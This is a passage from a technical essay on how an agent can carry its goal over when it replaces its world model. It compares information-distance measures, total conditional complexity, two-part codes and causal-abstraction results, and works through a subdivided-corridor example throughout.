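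More detail in the new record makes this worse. The normalised distance between the old and new corridor records is 1 − 2,000/12,000, or about 0.83. If each square contained 2^100 positions instead of 1,024, the new record would have about 102,000 bits and the distance would be about 0.98, close to that of two unrelated records, even though the new record would still determine every square. For an agent that wants to keep its old goal, the relevant measure is the fraction of the old description that it can't recover from the new one, K(x|y)/K(x). This is 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C, and adding detail to A doesn't change it.

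### Taking the smaller cost

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2008) went further in *New Information Distance Measure and Its Application in Question Answering System*, replacing the larger conditional complexity with the smaller one. To rank possible answers by their distance from a question, they used the min distance, min{K(x|y), K(y|x)}.

Vitányi and colleagues illustrate the reason with the question "Which city is Lake Washington by?" Seattle and Bellevue are both correct, but Seattle is better known. They estimated complexities from the number of web pages that contained each name, treating common names as simple because a good code gives common items short codewords. Bellevue had the smallest estimated max distance from the lake, at 6.33, compared with 7.54 for Seattle and 10.95 for Dallas. Bellevue was also closer than Seattle after normalisation, at 0.47 compared with 0.57.

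Seattle loses because it is connected to so many other things. Getting from the lake to the city takes fairly few bits, but getting from the city to the lake means picking the lake out of everything else that people write about Seattle. The max distance uses the direction that takes more bits. With the min distance instead, divided by the smaller of the two complexities, Seattle scored 0.43, Bellevue 0.45 and Dallas 0.77.

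The min distance can also be defined in terms of programs. A shared program p must turn x into y and y into x, but in each direction it may use an extra string containing information about the output that is irrelevant to the match. Only the length of p counts towards the distance. The combined length of p and the two extra strings can't exceed the ordinary information distance, since otherwise the extra strings could be x and y themselves. The shortest such p has min{K(x|y), K(y|x)} bits, up to a logarithmic term. In the Conversion Theorem, q corresponds to the shared program and d to the irrelevant information about the richer description. The min distance is then the max distance minus the length of d.

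If the new description is at least as complex as the old one, the recovery cost is the smaller of the two, up to the logarithmic term. For richer models, the min distance is therefore the recovery cost, and it ranks the three candidates in the same order (A, C, B). The min distance was introduced to deal with a similar problem of irrelevant detail, though not one involving utility functions.

The two differ when the new description is poorer. Suppose it consists of only the first 10 bits of x. A short program can compute it from x, so the min distance is close to 0, but recovering x takes another 990 bits. An agent that used the min distance would see nothing wrong with a new model that had lost almost everything its goal depended on.

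For the same reason, the min distance fails the triangle inequality. Let x and z be unrelated random strings of 1,000 bits each. Both are close to the pair (x,z), because a short program can extract either string from the pair. But x and z are 1,000 bits apart. *Information Distance: New Developments* (Vitányi, 2012) gives an example for a related distance based on web pages, in which a centaur resembles both men and horses, but men and horses are not much alike.

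This failure matters to an agent that revises its model more than once. Suppose that its first description is x, its second is the pair (x,z) and its third is z alone. The min distance is close to 0 at both steps, although by the end the agent has lost x completely. This is because the min distance uses the direction from new to old at the first step and from old to new at the second. The recovery cost always uses the direction from new to old, so it is close to 0 at the first step and 1,000 bits at the second, when x disappears.

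Vitányi and colleagues don't think the triangle inequality is a reasonable requirement for a question-answering system, because such a system works with partial information. They also point out that the min distance violates the density conditions for simple objects, and regard this as an advantage because a popular concept such as Seattle should be able to have many close neighbours. An old state with a large cell should also be able to have many close neighbours.

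The practical results are encouraging, but they are limited evidence about carrying over a goal. *Answer Validation by Information Distance Calculation* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2008) tested a normalised min distance on 109 factual questions with 20 candidate answers each. Using page counts from Google, it ranked a correct answer first for 69.7% of the questions, against 42.2% for an existing system that scored answers by word frequencies. That test didn't include the max distance, but Vitányi and colleagues compare the two, mainly through examples. For a question about when the research centre CERN was founded, the normalised max distance selected "52 years ago", which was correct in 2006, while the normalised min distance selected "1954". They also report that the unnormalised max and min distances both did about 8% worse than the normalised min distance. A good answer in these tests is often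 a popular one, but an agent doesn't need a bridge to be popular.

In more recent work, the choice of distance depends on the task. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating Human-Like Few-shot Learning with GPT-based Compression*, estimate K(x|y) by giving text y to a language model and adding up the bits needed to encode each successive token of x under the model's predicted probabilities. They then use these estimates to calculate normalised versions of the max distance, the min distance and the mean of the two directions. They include the min version for partial matching, where only portions of two objects correspond. A detailed new model and the old model it refines are a partial match.

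### When the larger cost is the right one

The max distance is still a reasonable measure of similarity. Programs that sort objects into a family tree usually start with a table containing one distance for each pair, and it would make little sense for one genome to be close to another but not the other way round. A one-directional measure would also put very simple objects close to everything, since they are easy to produce from any input. If the aim is to group similar objects, two objects that differ greatly in content should be far apart, even when one contains the other.

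*The similarity metric* offers some experimental support for symmetry. In its comparison of the mitochondrial genomes of 20 mammals, a distance based on K(x|y) alone produces a wrong tree, with a marsupial among the ferungulates, the group that includes cats, horses and whales. Vitányi and colleagues report that the normalised distance, estimated with compression software, gives a tree that matches the accepted classification on every branch. I don't think the direction explains much of this difference. The genomes all have about 18,000 bases, so their complexities should be similar, and by the identity K(x|y) and K(y|x) should then be about equal. The lack of normalisation and the errors of the compression software could be just as important.

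Psychologists have a similar reason to want a symmetric measure. In *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, Chater and Vitányi (2018) use information distance to extend a proposed psychological law that the probability of confusing two items falls exponentially with the distance between them. They assume symmetry, though they acknowledge that people tend to misremember complex things as simple, such as a wobbly street plan as a set of right angles, more often than the reverse. They attribute this mainly to details fading from memory. Assuming symmetry may be reasonable for a theory of similarity, but we can't ignore the asymmetry when judging a bridge, because a coarse-graining also turns complex descriptions into simple ones.

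The larger of the two conditional complexities is also the right measure when an agent has to convert in both directions. Suppose the agent keeps only its old corridor records and later has to reconstruct its exact positions. It will need about 10,000 bits that the old records don't contain, and the complexity of recovering the old records from the new ones doesn't include those bits. The larger complexity is also right for two agents, one with each model, that have to reproduce each other's records exactly using a single shared program. An agent that only evaluates new states with its old utility function never has to do either.

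The max distance also does better when an agent is deciding which old state a bridge should return for a given new state. Here the new description is fixed and the old one varies, the reverse of the cases so far. Suppose the agent has a typical new record of the 1,000 corridors and must choose between the correct old record and one that puts the agent in the leftmost square of every corridor. The max distance is about 10,000 bits for the correct record and 12,000 for the other, so minimizing it selects the correct record. The conditional complexity of the old record given the new one is close to 0 for both, because a short program can print "leftmost square" 1,000 times without using the new record.

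## What the cost of recovering the old model captures, and how it fails

To evaluate a new state n, an agent with a bridge φ computes the old state φ(n) and looks up its utility. It never has to compute a new state from an old one, which is the main reason to judge a bridge by its recovery cost, K(old|new), and ignore its refinement cost, K(new|old). But a low recovery cost doesn't guarantee a good bridge, as the record of 1,000 leftmost squares shows.

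### The argument from composition

The utility function U takes old states as input, so the details that distinguish new states in the same cell can't affect the result. For a coarse-graining with a short program, the refinement cost mostly measures the information in those details.

The agent may still need the details to act well, for example to plan around slippery positions within a square. But it can read its position from the new model, so it never has to reconstruct the position from the name of the square.

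We can state the argument in terms of program length. Suppose a computer receives U as an input. To compute U∘φ, it needs a program for φ and a fixed instruction to run that program on the new state and pass the result to U. Therefore

K(U∘φ|U) ≤ K(φ) + O(1),

where the constant doesn't depend on U or φ. The same bound holds if φ is stochastic. For a single new state, the same reasoning gives K(U(φ(n))|n,U) ≤ K(φ(n)|n) + O(1), which can be a much smaller bound because the program has to work for only one state.

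Neither bound includes the refinement cost. In the subdivided corridor, φ keeps the first two bits of the position, so K(U∘φ|U) is a small constant. If each square contained 2^100 positions instead of 1,024, the refinement cost would rise from 10 to 100 bits per position, but the same program would carry the utility function over.

For some goals, K(φ) counts far more information than the agent needs. If only the rightmost square has any value, a bridge can send the other 3,072 positions to any of the other three squares without changing U∘φ. There are 3^3,072 such bridges, or about 2^4,869, so most of them have a complexity of about 4,869 bits, yet they all give the same simple utility function. A patternless bridge like this is good enough for that goal but useless for an agent that wants to stand in the second square.

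The bound is tight for a goal that distinguishes all the old states. Suppose U assigns the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four squares. Then a short program can recover φ from U and U∘φ by matching each position to the square with the same value. Since U is also very simple, K(U∘φ|U) is at least K(φ) minus a constant. K(φ) is therefore a fair measure of what it takes to carry over an arbitrary goal.

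### Costs along a chain of models

An agent may replace its model many times. Let z be a description in the original model, y the corresponding description in the second model and x the one in the third. The triangle inequality holds for each direction of conditional complexity separately, so

K(z|x) ≤ K(y|x) + K(z|y) + O(1).

Symmetry is the only property of a metric that an agent gives up by using the recovery cost.

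The constant doesn't have to build up over a long series of replacements, because a single program can contain the number of replacements, k, and run k self-delimiting programs in order, each on the output of the previous one. Hutter lists an upper bound of about 1.1 log k bits plus a constant for encoding k. For 1,000 replacements, that is about 11 bits plus the constant.

As an example, let O0 be the model with squares and O1 the model with 1,024 positions in each square. The agent then adopts a third model, O2, that divides every position into 2^20 smaller ones but no longer keeps track of the last 100 of the 1,000 corridors. For typical records, the costs in bits are about:

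| Models compared | Recovery cost | Refinement cost |
|---|---|---|
| O0 and O1 | 0 | 10,000 |
| O1 and O2 | 1,200 | 18,000 |
| O0 and O2 | 200 | 27,000 |

Recovering the O1 record from the O2 record requires 12 bits for each of the 100 missing corridors, so the inequality guarantees that the agent can recover its original record with about 1,200 bits. It needs only 200, because the original record had two bits for each corridor. The other 1,000 bits describe places within squares, which didn't matter to the original goal. An agent that adds up its losses at each replacement may therefore greatly overestimate how much of its original goal it has lost, and should compare its latest model directly with the first.

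Research on causal models has found similar rules for errors in prediction. A causal model predicts what happens after an intervention, such as forcing a variable to a certain value, and an abstraction maps a detailed causal model to a coarser one. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) proposes that, under any measure of an abstraction's error, two abstractions with errors e and e′ should have a combined error of at most e + e′. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves such a bound for a chain of three models if the interventions at the three levels are compatible. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) points out that the combined error can be smaller than the error of the first abstraction alone. This happens in the table, where the cost falls from 1,200 bits to 200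 as the translation continues from O1 to O0.

### When the old description is simple

A program can ignore its input and print the old description from scratch, so K(old|new) is at most K(old) plus a constant. A very simple old description is therefore close to every new description by this measure. This is why Bennett and colleagues and Chater and Vitányi reject one-directional complexity as a distance, with the empty string as the extreme case.

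The objection matters for bridges too. Naming one square in the corridor takes only about two bits, so recovering that name from any chess position or weather map takes at most about two bits, plus a constant. Needing so few bits is no evidence that a model of chess contains anything that corresponds to the corridor.

The solution is to use the ratio K(old|new)/K(old), as in the comparison of candidates A, B and C. One minus this ratio is the share of the old information that the new description retains. Suppose the old record is typical, with 2,000 bits for the 1,000 corridors. A record of the weather doesn't shorten the program needed to produce the old record, so its share is 0. The record of positions shortens that program to almost nothing, so its share is nearly 1.

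For the empty string, both parts of the ratio are small constants that depend on the programming language, so the ratio is meaningless. That is reasonable, because an empty description contains no information to preserve. A record of 1,000 leftmost squares has nearly the same problem. But such records are rare, so an agent can avoid it by testing a bridge on long, typical records.

The closest published measure is the normalised min distance. When the old description is simpler than the new one, this distance equals K(old|new)/K(old), up to logarithmic error. Normalising stops very popular concepts from being selected too easily. Vitányi and colleagues report that the unnormalised max distance gave "God" as the answer to "Who is the greatest scientist of all?", while the normalised min distance gave "Newton".

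A share between 0 and 1 is harder to interpret. Bennett and colleagues warn that two strings can have a lot of mutual information even if no long string is easy to compute from each of them. For example, let the old description be a point (s,t) and the new one a line t = as + b that passes through it, where all the numbers are random integers modulo a large prime and each takes n bits to write. The point takes 2n bits. Given the line, s determines t, so the recovery cost is about n bits and the retained share is one half. But the line has a point for every value of s, so it contains almost no information about s by itself. Unless a is 0, the same is true of t. If the agent's utility depended only on s, retaining half of the old information wouldn't help it.

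### Two equally short maps

Even a retained share of 1 doesn't identify the right bridge. Suppose the new state is a pair (u,v), where u and v are independent random strings of the same length. Printing u takes a program of nearly the same length as printing v. If the agent knows only that its old state was a string of this length, it can't tell from program length whether to use u or v.

Vitányi and colleagues run into this problem with a question about Alan Turing. If the query contains only his name, and the possible answers are London, Wilmslow and Paris, the question could concern his birth, his death or something else. They solve this by adding a condition c, such as "is born in", to every complexity in the normalised min distance. The condition specifies the relation to look for, but it has to come from the question because the distance doesn't supply it.

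The corridor has the same ambiguity. The natural bridge reads the first two bits of a position, but a program of about the same length can read the third and fourth bits, which specify a quarter of the square containing that position. Both maps turn a random record of 1,000 positions into 2,000 random bits, so either translated record has about 2,000 bits of mutual information with the new record. Under the wrong map, an agent that wanted to reach the rightmost square would instead value being in the rightmost quarter of whatever square it was in.

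Another short program inverts the first two bits, swapping 00 with 11 and 01 with 10. This reverses the order of the squares and sends the agent to the wrong end of the corridor. The recovery cost barely rises, because the inversion loses no information about the squares and takes only a few more instructions to undo.

An agent with records of the same events in both models can test each map directly. At a random position, the first two bits match the next two with probability 1/4, so the wrong map has about a one in a trillion chance of giving the correct square at 20 independent random positions. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers two ontologies that describe the same situations using different features. Its definition of an ontology translation likewise requires a linear map from one to the other to produce the correct features for every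 situation.

But such a test requires matching records, or at least beliefs about the same events in both models. To use K(old|new), the agent must already know which old description goes with which new one, and it may not know this while it is still looking for the bridge.

### The constant map

An agent that chooses the bridge with the shortest program may end up indifferent between all outcomes. A constant map sends every new state to the same old state. Its program only has to print that old state, so if the state is simple, the program is within a constant of the shortest possible length. Under this map, U∘φ has the same value for every new state.

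Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a similar problem in inferring what people want from what they do. They explain behaviour using a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. One of the simplest explanations, in any reasonable programming language, is that the reward is always zero and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. Another explanation reverses the signs of the rewards and changes the planner to compensate. It is about as simple as the true explanation but attributes the opposite preferences to the person. These two explanations correspond to the constant map and the reversed corridor. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the inference needs assumptions that observation can't provide. An agent choosing a bridge is in a better position,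 because it has two models of the same world and can compare their predictions.

Machine learning researchers encounter constant maps when they train a model to predict its own internal representation of the world. *SJEPA* (2026), which rewards models for finding simple laws of motion, proves that the easiest solution can be to represent every observation by the same point. If the predictor leaves that point unchanged, its predictions are perfect and its law of motion is as simple as possible, but the representation contains no information about the world.

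This also happens in practice. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) describes training LeWM, a learned world model, without the term that prevents its representations from collapsing. Prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, but the planning success rate on four tasks dropped from 92% to 2%, 88% to 40%, 55.6% to 18%, and 74% to 48%. Most of these figures come from a single set of 50 attempts, so they are imprecise, but performance fell on every task.

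### What else a bridge has to match

The direction of conditional complexity determines only which bits to count. To tell which map between the two models is right, the agent also has to compare how the models behave.

One requirement is that the two models' dynamics match. Translating a new state and then applying an action in the old model should give the same result as applying the action in the new model and then translating. De Blanc writes the old and new models' transitions under action x as matrices T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ, which makes the condition φT₁ˣ = T₀ˣφ. De Blanc's own criterion is more demanding because it also measures how well the old model can simulate the new one.

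In the subdivided corridor, this condition alone is enough to pick out the natural bridge from the 2^8,192 possible maps. If the agent is in the rightmost square and tries to move right, its position doesn't change. That position must therefore map to an old square where moving right has no effect, and only the old rightmost square is like that. By the same reasoning, positions in the leftmost square must map to the old leftmost square. One step to the right from there must lead to the second old square, and another step to the third. The map that reads the third and fourth bits fails because those bits never change when the agent moves, and the reversed map fails because it turns moves to the right into moves to the left.

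Matching dynamics also lets the agent carry over its long-term plans. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers maps that preserve both transitions and rewards. It proves that updating the values of old states and then carrying them over to the new model gives the same result as carrying them over first and updating them there. An update recalculates a state's value from its immediate reward and the values of the states that may follow. The best long-term value the agent can achieve from a new state therefore equals the best it can achieve from the old counterpart. If the agent defines its new rewards as U∘φ, they match the old ones automatically, even when φ is absurd, so only the transitions provide a real test of φ.

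The dynamics don't always identify a unique map. Suppose the new model includes a second robot, in another corridor, that copies every move the agent makes. Both robots' squares change according to the same rules, so a map that reads the copy's square passes the test too. The agent then also needs to require that the old model predict the same observations from φ(n) as the new model predicts from n. In de Blanc's corridor, the agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. If the agent is at the right end and the copy isn't, the map that reads the copy's square predicts the wrong observation.

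To test a criterion that combines dynamics and predictions, de Blanc used the corridor that turns out to have five squares instead of four. No map can match the two models exactly, so a program searched for the pair of maps, one in each direction, with the smallest total error. The best result from 10 runs matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. Only the right end then had a utility of 1, as we would hope. But the search also found several worse solutions that small changes couldn't improve, and de Blanc says the method isn't practical for large models.

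The final requirement is to retain the distinctions between old states. A constant map usually fails the other tests, but it can match the dynamics if it sends everything to an old state that no action can leave, such as "the robot has broken down". If the old model also predicts the same observations in every state, the constant map may pass the observation test too.

Standard definitions in reinforcement learning prevent this by requiring the map to be surjective, which means that at least one new state maps to each old state. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives a definition of this kind for maps that combine states and actions. Surjectivity alone is a weak condition. A map could send one position to each of three squares and the other 4,093 to the fourth. The translation of 1,000 random positions would contain only about 10 bits of information, compared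 with 2,000 under the natural bridge. The agent should also check how much information a typical translated record contains.

Requiring surjectivity can also be too strict, because the old model may include states that don't exist. If the corridor turns out to have only three squares, a deterministic bridge can't reach all four old ones. The agent can still map the right end of the new corridor to the right end of the old one, since moving right has no effect at either end, and leave one of the old middle squares without a counterpart. This would preserve its goal of standing at the right end, but not a goal of standing in the missing square.

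## The cost of a map defined on every state

K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that turns one new description y into one old description x. That program may do anything with other inputs, including run forever. An agent's bridge has to be a single program that works on every state its plans might lead to, because the agent must choose it before knowing which states will occur. The agent compares plans by averaging the utilities of the states each might lead to, and a single state without a utility leaves the average undefined.

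### Programs that halt on every input

A program is total if it halts on every input. The total conditional complexity CT(x|y) is the smallest complexity of a total program that outputs x when given y. The results below compare it with C(x|y), the plain version of conditional complexity, which differs from K(x|y) by at most a logarithmic term. CT(x|y) is at least C(x|y), up to a constant, because fewer programs qualify. It can't be much larger than C(x), because a total program can contain the shortest description of x and print x whatever its input.

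Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin (2012) prove in *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* that for every n, there are n-bit strings x and y for which C(x|y) is at most a constant but CT(x|y) is at least n. A short program turns y into x, but any program that does so and halts on every input must be at least as long as x.

The proof uses a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice builds a function A by picking n-bit strings one at a time and giving each an n-bit value, which she can't change later. Bob lists fewer than 2^n total functions from n-bit strings to n-bit strings. Alice wins if, once both have stopped, she has given some string y a value that none of Bob's functions gives it.

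Alice starts by picking any string y and giving it a value x. If Bob never lists a function that sends y to x, she wins. If he does, she picks a new string and gives it a value that none of the functions he has listed so far assigns to it. Such a value always exists because there are 2^n possible values and Bob can list at most 2^n − 1 functions. The same limit ensures that Alice doesn't run out of strings.

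When n is 2, for example, there are four strings and Bob can list three functions. Suppose Alice sets A(00) = 00 and Bob replies with the function that leaves every string unchanged. Alice sets A(01) = 00, and Bob replies with the function that sends everything to 00. Bob's two functions send 10 to 10 and 00, so Alice sets A(10) = 01. Whatever function Bob lists third, his functions send 11 to at most three of the four strings, and Alice sets A(11) to one that is left.

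To get the theorem from the game, let Bob list every total function of complexity below n on n-bit strings. By the counting argument, there are fewer than 2^n of these. Bob can find them by running programs in parallel and listing a function once its program has halted on every n-bit string. Take the y with which Alice wins, and let x be A(y). A fixed program can compute x from y by finding n from the length of y, replaying the game and waiting for Alice to give y a value, so C(x|y) is at most a constant. But no total program of complexity below n sends y to x, since Bob would have listed its function.

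The replaying program isn't total, because it waits forever on any string that Alice never picks. For large n such strings must exist, because otherwise the program would compute a total function of low complexity on the n-bit strings, and Bob would have listed it. An agent that used such a program as a bridge could find that it works on every state tried so far, but have no way to know whether it will halt on the next one.

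These strings come from an artificial construction. *On information content in certain objects* (Vereshchagin, 2023) gives what it describes as the first natural examples, which are the number of strings with complexity below n and the alphabetically first n-bit string with complexity at least n. Short programs can compute each from the other, apart from a small shift in n, but for some programming languages the total conditional complexities grow in proportion to n. Both objects depend on which programs halt, which no program can decide in general. Most bridges don't depend on this. In the corridor, the program that keeps the first two bits of a position halts on every input, so requiring totality doesn't make it any longer.

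*Some properties of antistochastic strings* (2014) shows that total conditional complexity doesn't obey symmetry of information, the identity that linked the two directions. The strings from the game violate the chain rule. A short program computes x from y, so the pair is about as complex as y alone, but C(y) + CT(x|y) is at least n bits larger. An agent that requires total maps therefore can't work out the refinement complexity from the recovery complexity and the complexities of the two descriptions, so it would have to estimate each direction separately.

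### A reversible map can cost the sum

Information distance concerns a program that converts two particular strings into each other. A stricter requirement is that the program compute a bijection, a map that pairs every string with exactly one string and so has an inverse everywhere. An agent might want a bijection if its new model only relabels the old states.

Muchnik and colleagues show that for any strings x and y of at most n bits, a program of complexity at most CT(x|y) + CT(y|x) + O(log n) computes a bijection that sends x to y. Let p be a total program that sends x to y, and q a total program that sends y to x. Two strings u and v form a pair when p sends u to v and q sends v back to u, so no string can have two partners. A computer can find all the pairs among strings of at most n bits because p and q always halt. It can then match the leftover strings in any fixed order and leave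 longer strings unchanged.

For information distance, the length of the longer of the two programs is enough. *Game interpretation of Kolmogorov complexity* (Muchnik, Mezhirov and colleagues, 2010) explains why the obvious argument for the same bound on bijections fails. Suppose there are m candidates for p and m for q, and join u to v if some p sends u to v and some q sends v to u. Each string then has at most m partners, so by a standard theorem about matchings, m bijections cover all the pairs, and specifying one takes only log m bits. But a computer searching for total functions finds them one at a time and has no way to determine whether more remain. It has to provide bijections for the pairs it has found so far, and each discovery may require a new set. This gives about m² bijections, and specifying one takes 2 log m bits.

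Muchnik, Shen and Vyugin prove that no method avoids this. If n > 2k, there are n-bit strings x and y, each of complexity at most k + O(log n), such that every program for a bijection sending x to y has complexity at least 2k − O(1). Their proof uses another game, played on two copies of the set of n-bit strings. Alice marks up to 2^k strings in each copy, and Bob lists up to 2^(2k−2) bijections between the copies. Bob wins if, for every marked x in the first copy and every marked y in the second, one of his bijections sends x to y.

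Alice marks strings in the two copies alternately. Each time, she waits for Bob to connect the new string to every marked string on the other side. A bijection gives a string only one partner, so he needs a separate bijection for each connection. If none of the connections existed in advance, he would need 2^k × 2^k = 2^(2k) bijections, four times as many as he has.

Some connections may already exist by accident, since each bijection connects every string to something. But Bob's bijections connect a marked string to at most 2^(2k−2) strings, less than a quarter of those on the other side. So Alice can always find a string connected to at most about a quarter of the marked strings on the other side, and Bob has to provide new bijections for the rest. He still needs at least half of the original 2^(2k) bijections, which is twice as many as he has.

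If Bob lists every bijection whose program has complexity below 2k − 2, some marked pair (x,y) remains unconnected. A program can identify x or y by its place in the order of marking, which takes k bits, plus a logarithmic number of bits for n and k. A total program can print either string from this description, so CT(x|y) and CT(y|x) are at most about k. If k is 1,000, a total program for either direction needs at most about 1,000 bits, but any bijection that connects x and y needs at least about 2,000.

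A reversible bridge may need a program as long as the programs for the two directions combined. An agent that only evaluates new states needs only a program of length CT(old|new). If the new model relabels the old states, requiring a reversible program could double the length of the bridge without changing U∘φ.

### Describing a map before seeing its input

Even when the map need not be total, there is a small difference between K(x|y) and the complexity of the simplest map that sends y to x. Plain complexity has no such difference, since C(x|y) equals the smallest C(q) among programs q that turn y into x, up to a constant. Bauwens warns that this equality fails for K. K(x|y) is at most the smallest K(q) among these programs, up to a constant, but no constant bounds the difference.

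The proof takes y to be the number n and x to be any n-bit string. A computer given n can copy the next n bits of its program to the output and stop, so K(x|n) is at most n plus a constant. Suppose each x also had a program q that turned n into x, with K(q) at most n + c for some fixed c. The 2^n strings of length n would need 2^n different programs, each contributing at least 2^(−n−c) to the sum of 2^(−K(q)) over all programs, so together they would contribute at least 2^(−c) for every n. The same program may serve for several lengths, but if we remove any finite set of programs from the sum, at least half of the 2^n programs for a large enough n remain. The remainder would therefore never fall below 2^(−c−1), which is impossible because the whole sum is at most 1, so removing enough programs must make the remainder arbitrarily small.

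The difference arises because a program that is given y can use y to work out where the program ends, while the description of a map has to mark its own end without help from the input. An agent that fixes a bridge in advance needs a description of the second kind.

The penalty is only logarithmic, however. By the result for plain complexity, some program that turns y into x has plain complexity of about C(x|y), which is at most K(x|y) plus a constant. Marking the end of that program's description adds a logarithmic number of bits. Totality is the more serious requirement because it can add n bits.

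### The old model and the map are different things to describe

K(O0|O1) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the old model when given the new one. The corresponding length for the map φ is K(φ|O0,O1), where the program is given both models. An agent that is changing models has both of them, so K(φ|O0,O1) is a reasonable measure of what it still needs to find.

Either description can be long when the other is short. For the corridor, K(O0|O1) is tiny, but a patternless map takes about 8,192 bits to describe, even with both models as input. Suppose instead that an old model of a building records the colour of each of 1,000 rooms, randomly red or blue, and the new model omits the colours. Describing the old model given the new one then takes about 1,000 bits, but the bridge may be short because it may only have to read off a room number.

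The right map can have a very short description when both models are given. Suppose a computable test, such as matching the dynamics, rules out all but one of finitely many maps. A program can then try every map and keep the one that passes, so K(φ|O0,O1) is at most the length of the test plus a constant, however long the program for φ would be without the two models. If m maps pass, choosing among them takes another log m bits. For example, if a second robot copies every move the agent makes, two maps match the dynamics, and one extra bit selects the right one.

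The search for the map φ may take far too long to carry out even when K(φ|O0,O1) is very small, because this quantity measures only how much information the agent lacks.

### A score for maps that make mistakes

An agent may not find any map that is both simple and exact, so it needs a way to trade simplicity against exactness. One way is to use a two-part code. Suppose the agent has an old record x and a new record y of the same events. It can describe x with a program for a map φ and a list of the corrections that turn φ(y) into x. The score of φ is the combined length of the program and the list.

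The record contains 1,000 random positions, one in each corridor. Specifying an entry in a list of 1,000 takes about 10 bits and naming its correct square takes 2, so each correction takes about 12 bits. If the map gets most entries wrong, correcting them takes more bits than writing out the whole old record, which takes 2,000. The table gives the approximate scores in bits, ignoring small constants. The slightly wrong map puts the boundary between the second and third squares 16 positions too far to the right, and specifying that boundary takes up to 12 bits.

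| Map | Program | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first two bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly wrong boundary | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Reverses the order of the squares | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Patternless | 8,192 | 2,000 | 10,192 |

The slightly wrong map misplaces 16 of the 4,096 positions, or 1 in 256, so it makes about 4 mistakes in the record. The reversed map is as short as the exact one, up to a constant, but gets every entry wrong. The corrections have to be an explicit list because, if any program could serve as the correction, a few instructions would reverse the squares again and the reversed map would score almost as well as the exact one. The constant map, which gets about three quarters of the entries wrong, also scores about 2,000.

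Here the exact map is also the shortest, so the agent doesn't have to trade accuracy against length. Suppose instead that the true boundary is 16 positions further right. The exact map then takes about 12 bits more than the map that keeps the first two bits, but the shorter map makes a mistake about once every 256 positions, and correcting each mistake also takes about 12 bits. With a record of 100 positions, the shorter map will usually have the better score. With 1,000 positions, the exact map needs about 12 extra bits while the shorter one needs about 48 bits of corrections, and the gap widens as the record grows.

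The score counts all mistakes equally, although some may matter more to the goal. If only the rightmost square has value, a misplaced boundary between the second and third squares doesn't affect U∘φ. The same mistake at the edge of the rightmost square gives 16 positions the wrong utility, but each correction takes 12 bits in both cases.

The two-part code also works in only one direction. The program and the corrections together turn the new record into the old one, so the score is at least K(x|y), up to a constant. The score doesn't include the bits needed to recover the places inside the squares.

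In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi uses two-part codes to separate the regularities in a string from its accidental details. In one example, the string records observations of planets and stars. The first part of the code contains the laws of gravity and the observation settings, and the second contains the measurement errors. Among the codes as short as the shortest description of the string, he looks for the one with the simplest first part and takes that part to be the meaningful information.

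This works only if the first part is a total function. If partial functions were allowed, the first part could be a universal computer, which can run any program, and the second part could contain the real program and the data. The combined length would hardly change, but the first part would be the same for every string and so would contain almost no information about any of them. No total function can simulate all the others. Vitányi finds that finite sets, computable probability distributions and total functions give the same amount of meaningful information, up to a logarithmic term, and that the separation fails only when the functions may be partial.

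The separation between the map and the corrections matters because an agent can apply only the map to new states. Corrections to a record of past positions can't help it evaluate a position it has never visited. If a universal computer could count as the map, the corrections could contain all the information about how positions correspond to squares, and the agent would have learned nothing it could use in new positions.

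### When there is no limit on the map

Research on neural networks shows what can go wrong when a one-way map may be arbitrarily complicated. Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network (the detailed model) implements a simple algorithm (the coarse one). They look for a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables such that changing a variable has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change inside the network.

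*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any algorithm matches any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set and that the order of the algorithm's steps fits the network's layers. It also assumes that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that for each possible output, every layer has some internal state that leads to it. A complicated enough map can then identify the input from the internal state and find a state that produces whatever output the algorithm requires.

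In their experiments, they found such maps even for networks that couldn't do the task. The networks were language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each input introduced two people and described one of them giving something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The algorithm did this by checking the order in which the names appeared. With a neural network as the map, the match was nearly perfect for models of every size before training, when their parameters were still random. Such a map also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, although those models never learned the task.

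The complexity of the map was more informative than its accuracy. For the largest model, an eight-layer map matched almost perfectly throughout training. Maps with one or two layers became sufficient as training went on, and a linear map came close only for the fully trained model. We would expect this if K(φ|O0,O1) fell as the network learned the task, since the map would have to contain less of the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. A two-part code does set a trade-off between them, but the result depends on the programming language and on how much data the agent has.

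The learned map did badly when the people in the test sentences had names that never appeared in training. It had apparently encoded facts about particular names, which don't help with a new name, just as a list of corrections doesn't help with a new position.

The test for networks is weaker than the dynamics test that picked out the natural bridge in the corridor. The network test compares only final outputs, and the map also determines how the researchers alter the network's internal state, so a complicated map can make the network produce the required answer. Even an exact match may leave the correspondence unclear. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions doesn't show where the detailed model represents each variable of the coarse one.

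A common remedy is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reviews the debate over this limit. Some neuroscientists think that arbitrary linear maps are already too permissive, while others think the limit is unnecessarily strict. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can store them in a clearly non-linear way, so a linear map could miss a real correspondence.

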